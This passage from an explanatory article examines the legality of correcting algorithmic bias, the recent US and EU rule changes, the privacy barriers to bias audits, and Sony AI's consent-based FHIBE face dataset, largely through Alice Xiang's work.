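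Ho and Xiang acknowledged that this would leave much discrimination uncorrected. A new company with no history of discrimination might be unable to act, even if it measured bias in its model before launch. They also warned that the law on contracting was unstable. *Students for Fair Admissions* still allowed governments to remedy specific, identified discrimination, so their basic argument still held. But in July 2023 a federal court stopped the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain minority groups were disadvantaged. Agencies that want to use such preferences in contracting now need better evidence.

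Their analysis applies mainly to government bodies, though they say much of the law for private companies is similar. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, also considered private employers' use of race-aware algorithms to offset a disparate impact and found that the answers were "not clear".

### Is correcting bias affirmative action at all?

Ho and Xiang assume that courts will probably treat most methods of reducing bias as affirmative action. The legal scholar Pauline Kim thinks this concedes too much. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), she argues that scholars who rely on affirmative action law imply that preventing bias against Black people discriminates against white people, and so accept a heavy burden of justification. They also make the original algorithm look like a neutral measure of merit, when its designers chose what data it would use and what it would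 predict. In her view, many race-aware steps in designing a model are not disparate treatment and need no special justification.

After an audit by race, the bank could take such a step by replacing length of credit history with a record of rent payments for every applicant. It would have considered race to find the problem, but no member of group A could complain of facing a stricter rule than members of group B. Nachbar, in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), is similarly optimistic. He treats rejecting a biased algorithm and choosing its replacement as separate decisions with different legal requirements, and argues that this gives companies considerable flexibility under existing law.

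These arguments narrow Xiang's warning but do not refute it. Xiang partly agrees with Kim in her Tennessee article, where she doubts that using race in training data to reduce bias would prove an intent to discriminate. However, redesigning a single rule that applies to everyone does not always work. In the software example, the model improves because it gives the same course count a different weight for different groups. Kim's argument helps least with this kind of model, and a court is most likely to object to it.

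### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability. The order did not repeal any statute, so workers can still bring their own disparate impact claims under the Civil Rights Act.

The change in lending was larger. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and limiting special credit programmes, which let lenders design loans for disadvantaged groups. By June 2026 it had rolled back its fair-lending rules and was withdrawing its 2020 guidance on such programmes as "now outdated", according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings* (Lee, 2026) reported that the bureau wanted to remove potentially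 confusing language before the revised rules arrived.

On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association sued. They accuse the bureau of eliminating or narrowing three longstanding protections, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. It was the second lawsuit against the changes, according to a Law360 headline, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

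These changes make Xiang's warning more urgent for the bank. The bank now has less reason to fear a federal case over its original cut-off, but lowering the cut-off for group B is as risky as before. The special credit programmes had also given lenders a legal way to consider race openly.

State laws differ. A Texas law in force since January 2026 bans AI systems built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. An Illinois law that took effect the same day forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a proxy for protected attributes. Under California rules from October 2025, a court can consider whether an employer tested its system for bias.

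Colorado's 2024 AI law came closest to Xiang's position, because its definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded companies' own testing to find and reduce discrimination. Legislators postponed the law in August 2025. That December, President Trump criticised it in an executive order and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A state law that encouraged companies to correct bias could not protect them from a federal claim of disparate treatment.

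## What data does a bias audit need, and does privacy law allow it?

Many companies that want to audit a system have examples to test it on but no record of which group each person belongs to. Without that record, the bank in the first loan example would see an overall rejection rate of 20 per cent among applicants who would repay, but not that the rate was 10 per cent for white applicants and 30 per cent for Black applicants.

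Guessing race is only a partial solution, because wrong guesses can hide part of a disparity. Suppose the bank infers race from surnames and addresses, and misclassifies a random fifth of each group. Some Black applicants are then counted as white and some white applicants as Black, so the bank measures rejection rates of 14 and 26 per cent, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

### Why companies don't have the data

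For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations who worked on fairness or on rules about demographic data. Xiang was the senior author. Most participants worked for technology companies, and about four in five were in the United States. In video calls of about an hour, the researchers asked for examples of attempts, including failed ones, to check for bias using demographic data. They recruited partly through their own professional networks, so the study is better evidence of why companies lack this data than of how many lack it.

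Almost every participant described getting demographic data as a significant barrier. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had age and gender, but few had race unless they worked in hiring, healthcare or parts of finance. "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" said a participant who worked in social media.

The GDPR explains much of this difference, because it gives special protection to data about race but not to age or gender. Few participants thought it banned data about race outright, but their legal teams usually preferred to avoid the risk, even though most of them worked in the United States.

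American law requires mortgage lenders to record applicants' demographic data but nearly bars lenders offering other kinds of credit from doing so. Some of those other lenders therefore infer race from surnames and addresses. Their compliance staff test each finished model and send it back if it discriminates, but the engineers never see the racial data. This makes it harder for the engineers to game the test, but also to learn what went wrong.

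Some companies also preferred not to know whether their systems were biased, because their lawyers feared that if an audit found bias and nobody had a plan to fix it, the results could end up in a lawsuit. When one social media team asked users for more demographic information to make search results more diverse, the users refused because they wondered what the company would then hide from them.

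A legal exception for audits would not remove that distrust, and Andrus and colleagues declined to recommend simply lowering the barriers. They wanted clearer law and a say for the people whose data companies use. One of their healthcare cases shows how good data can help. A model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for patients who spoke English as a second language, and staff traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language material about the infection, which they could address without changing the algorithm.

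### Being seen and being mis-seen

Images are harder to audit than loan records. A bank can remove names from a table, but a face recognition test needs faces, and a face identifies a person. Xiang (2022) describes the resulting conflict in *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"*. People are "seen" when developers collect images of them to build or test a system. They are "mis-seen" when a system fails to detect them, confuses them with someone else or labels them wrongly. Privacy law protects people from being seen without consent, but no general law protects them from being mis-seen.

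The most concrete harms of being seen that US courts have recognised are greater risks of identity theft and surveillance. Xiang thinks both have little to do with training data. A police system identifies a suspect by comparing a photo with a reference set of known people. This exposes anyone in the reference set, but an anonymous photo used to train the system doesn't identify anyone. People whose photos are used for training still lose control over their images, which may help build a technology they oppose. Courts disagree about whether that loss of control alone is an injury.

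People mis-seen by face recognition can lose their freedom. In 2019 police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, because of a faulty face match. He was jailed for ten days and spent almost $5,000 on his defence before the case collapsed. Most failures have less serious consequences. When Florida used face recognition to check people claiming unemployment benefits, those it could not verify waited two to six hours for a video call. Xiang imagines a worker whose phone, train station, café and office door all fail to recognise her. She probably could not sue over any of it, but she would live as a second-class citizen. Xiang admits the example is extreme and that occasional failures are much more likely.

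### Diversity in Faces

IBM discovered how hard it is to avoid both harms. In 2019 its researchers released Diversity in Faces, a set of images meant to reduce bias in face recognition. The set was far more varied than earlier ones, and it was well received until journalists pointed out that the images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The photographers had chosen licences that allowed reuse, but the people in the pictures had never agreed to let their images be used to develop face recognition.

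Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect scans of face geometry, and lets individuals sue. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. People in the Flickr photos sued IBM, as well as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had used the dataset to make their own systems fairer. IBM left the face recognition business, partly because of the controversy.

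Meanwhile COCO, another dataset built from Flickr photos, remained one of the most popular in computer vision. Its pictures of keyboards and computer mice feature men more often than women, so models trained on it can learn that stereotype. IBM drew more legal attention because it tried to measure diversity. It had no record of anyone's race, so its researchers calculated skin colour and facial proportions instead, and the Illinois law protects face measurements.

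The plaintiffs still had a reasonable complaint, since a good purpose does not remove the need for consent. The law proved less strict than the first headlines suggested. In 2021 a federal court in Washington State dismissed the claim that Microsoft had unlawfully profited from the images, but let the same claim against Amazon continue because Amazon might have used them as a reference set. In October 2022 the court ruled for both companies because too little of their conduct had taken place in Illinois. But by then developers had learned that a fairness project could lead to years of litigation.

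### Her remedies

Xiang considers several ways to reconcile bias audits with privacy law and is most cautious about weakening the law. Lawmakers could drop the consent rules for images used to develop a system but keep them for images the system processes in use. That would let small companies build diverse datasets from public photos, but people would lose their say over what their faces are used to create. She is more comfortable letting companies collect demographic data solely for audits, which she says would weaken privacy only narrowly.

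Xiang prefers to have a trusted third party collect the data. Designing a consent form that works in every country costs the same for a thousand images as for a million, so a shared organisation could spread the cost. Deciding who should run it is harder. A government body would not necessarily behave better than a company, since the US standards agency NIST tests face recognition on police mugshots and pictures of exploited children. Microsoft tried to collect images responsibly through a platform called Trove, which gathered over 60,000 before the company closed it in 2021.

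Technical fixes have limits. Software that blurs faces must first find and process them, which may require consent. Synthetic faces usually come from models trained on real ones.

Xiang also proposes a legal right not to be mis-seen. It could guarantee everyone a minimum level of performance, or forbid systems that work much worse for some groups than for others. Individuals could sue to enforce it, or a government agency could audit products. Product liability law is a poor substitute because it mostly covers injury and property damage, and a product that works well for nearly everyone rarely counts as unreasonably dangerous. Xiang does not say how large a performance gap would break the law. She acknowledges that the right would not solve the problem of consent, so lawmakers would have to tell companies how they may collect the data they need to comply.

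### What the law now allows

The EU has gone further than the United States in permitting data collection for audits. Its AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as race, to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a replaced that rule on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new article extends the permission to developers of other AI systems and to the companies that use them.

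Developers of high-risk AI systems may use sensitive data to correct bias only when it is "strictly necessary", a standard that lawmakers reinstated in the final deal, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must also limit reuse, keep the data secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The law firm DLA Piper describes these safeguards as cumulative, so a developer has to meet all of them.

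Deletion protects the people in the data, but bias can return whenever a company retrains its model, and by then the company may have deleted the data it would need to detect the bias. Cautious legal teams like those Andrus and colleagues heard about may also hesitate over what is "strictly necessary". And companies have little reason to hurry, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

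Xiang has made no known comment on Article 4a. In her 2022 article, she saw a similar exception in the draft Act as a sign that policymakers had begun to recognize the problem, and suggested that the United States could copy it. In a footnote, she called it notable that the draft did not require companies to assess disparate impact.

She has no known public position on New York City's hiring law either. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias by sex and race within the past year. She has proposed government audits as one remedy for computer vision, but that doesn't show what she thinks of this law.

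### How FHIBE works

Companies depend less on legal exceptions when they get people's consent, and Xiang's team at Sony AI built the FHIBE dataset to show that they can get it. The dataset contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people, according to Sony AI's *Data Card*. The people come from 81 countries or regions, and Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly* reports that they received detailed information about the project and its risks before agreeing. Sony paid them and lets them withdraw their images.

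Xiang explained in 2022 that it is difficult to let people withdraw their photos from a dataset. A company that erases every identifying detail can no longer find a person's photos when asked to delete them, so it has to keep some personal data to honour the request. Withdrawal from a public dataset is harder still, because other people will already have downloaded copies.

Participants described themselves, which avoids the guesswork in some earlier datasets. For FairFace, for example, paid online workers guessed people's race, gender and age from photos, and images were discarded if no two workers agreed. Xiang worried that discarding these images would leave out multiracial and transgender people. Her team asked for pronouns instead of gender identity or sex, because people often share their pronouns publicly and pronouns reveal less. The team also excluded children. This made the dataset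 less representative, but she told AIhub that children's privacy and rights raised too many complications.

FHIBE also records details such as hairstyle, eye colour, pose and background, which can help to reveal and explain gaps in performance. The team reported in Nature that some models were less accurate for people who use "she" and "her", and traced part of the difference to their more varied hairstyles. Some models that answer questions about pictures gave stereotyped answers about a person's job, which varied with pronouns and ancestry. When asked what crime someone had committed, these types of models produced toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry.

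FHIBE is too small to test every combination of characteristics. In her 2022 article, Xiang calculated that three genders, three age groups, five ancestries, five kinds of scene, three camera angles and two kinds of lighting would produce 1,350 subgroups. If FHIBE's images were spread evenly across them, each subgroup would have fewer than eight. The dataset can reveal large gaps between broad groups, but a company worried about older women in poor light, for example, would need more images.

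Xiang says many institutions have downloaded FHIBE, but gives no figure. Even a download count would not show how many developers changed a model because of FHIBE.

An audit also depends on what it measures, as Xiang argued in a 2024 Fortune article on skin colour. Suppose a face detector misses 2 per cent of people with light, reddish skin, 10 per cent of people with light, yellowish skin and 6 per cent of people with dark skin. If the two light-skinned groups are equally large, an audit that compares only light with dark skin will find a 6 per cent miss rate for both and report no bias. Measuring hue as well would reveal the gap between the two light-skinned groups. Developers can estimate lightness and hue from the image without asking about race, although lighting and cameras alter how skin looks.

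### Why companies still scrape the web

Scraped photos are cheap and varied. When Xiang asked vendors for images of consenting people, some quoted as much as $40 per image. Paid participants also tend to send stiff, posed pictures, so a model trained on them may work poorly in a crowded street. Apple used more than a billion images to develop Face ID, and Facebook trained an object recognition model on a billion public Instagram photos. Few other companies have users who upload pictures for free, so a strict consent rule could entrench the largest platforms.

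Professional norms matter too. Xiang cites a Nature survey in which more than half the researchers who responded thought they did not need informed consent to use face images. Some who believed in consent said they would still use datasets without it. She told AIhub that developers commonly assume the best models need as much data from the internet as possible, which leaves a false choice between using unethical data and having no AI.

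Xiang wrote in TIME about the public's "data nihilism". If people assume that companies already have their photos, they have little reason to demand consent or payment, and companies have little reason to offer either. FHIBE is partly an attempt to change this.

Xiang applies the same principle to artists and musicians, and wants AI developers to get their permission and pay them. Copyright can help creators because they often own their work. It does much less for people in photographs, since the copyright normally belongs to the photographer. Photographers on Flickr, for example, could license their pictures for reuse without asking the people in them. A system that paid only copyright holders would leave out the people in the pictures, who were Xiang's original concern.

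Xiang's emphasis has shifted since 2022. In an article that year, she wrote sympathetically about the view that software learning from public photos does no more harm than a person looking at them, though she also set out the case for control. By 2026 she was accusing governments of tolerating careless collection. She never endorsed unrestricted scraping, so the two positions are compatible, but in the 2022 article she was more open to using public images without consent than her recent remarks suggest.

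### Does better recognition help surveillance?

Some people would prefer AI to be bad at recognising them. If face recognition worked as well on Black people as on white people, police could track Black people more easily, so a campaign for diverse data might improve the tools used against the people it was meant to help.

Xiang replies that poor accuracy has not protected anyone. Police used face recognition on Black people even though it was unreliable, and arrested innocent men as a result. In her Sony AI summary of *Being 'Seen' vs. 'Mis-Seen'*, she says governments can solve this problem in law enforcement by banning the technology. But a ban on police use would not help a self-driving car detect pedestrians. She therefore treats which uses to allow and how well the permitted ones should work as separate questions.

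This argument is convincing for cars, because nobody benefits from going undetected by one, but it is less convincing for face identification. Xiang notes that developers usually train a general model first and adapt it later, so the same photos could improve both a holiday album and a surveillance network, and the person who supplied them can't choose which. Racial differences in error rates have also been one of the strongest arguments for restricting police use. A more accurate system would weaken that argument, but police could still use it to track people. Whether a system is accurate and whether police should use it are separate questions in principle, but it matters which one governments answer first. Xiang called moratoriums on police use reasonable, but pointed out that the American ones cover only certain places and government uses.

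### Could companies collect training data this way?

FHIBE shows that a company can gather a useful test set with consent, but training a large model takes far more images. A billion images would be nearly 100,000 times the size of FHIBE. They would cost $40 billion at $40 each, or $6 billion at $6 each, another price Xiang cites. Some expenses, such as designing the consent process, would not grow with the dataset, but paying every participant and checking every picture would. Xiang and her coauthors acknowledged that even their small dataset was challenging and expensive to make, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

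Xiang calls FHIBE a proof of concept and hopes that others can copy its methods more cheaply. She also wants researchers to find ways to train good models on less data, so that the amount they need and the amount they can collect ethically might "meet in the middle". A company could already adapt an existing model with a small, consented dataset, but that model would probably still have been trained on scraped images. Until someone trains a competitive general model entirely on consented data, FHIBE is much better evidence that such data can suffice for testing models than for training them.
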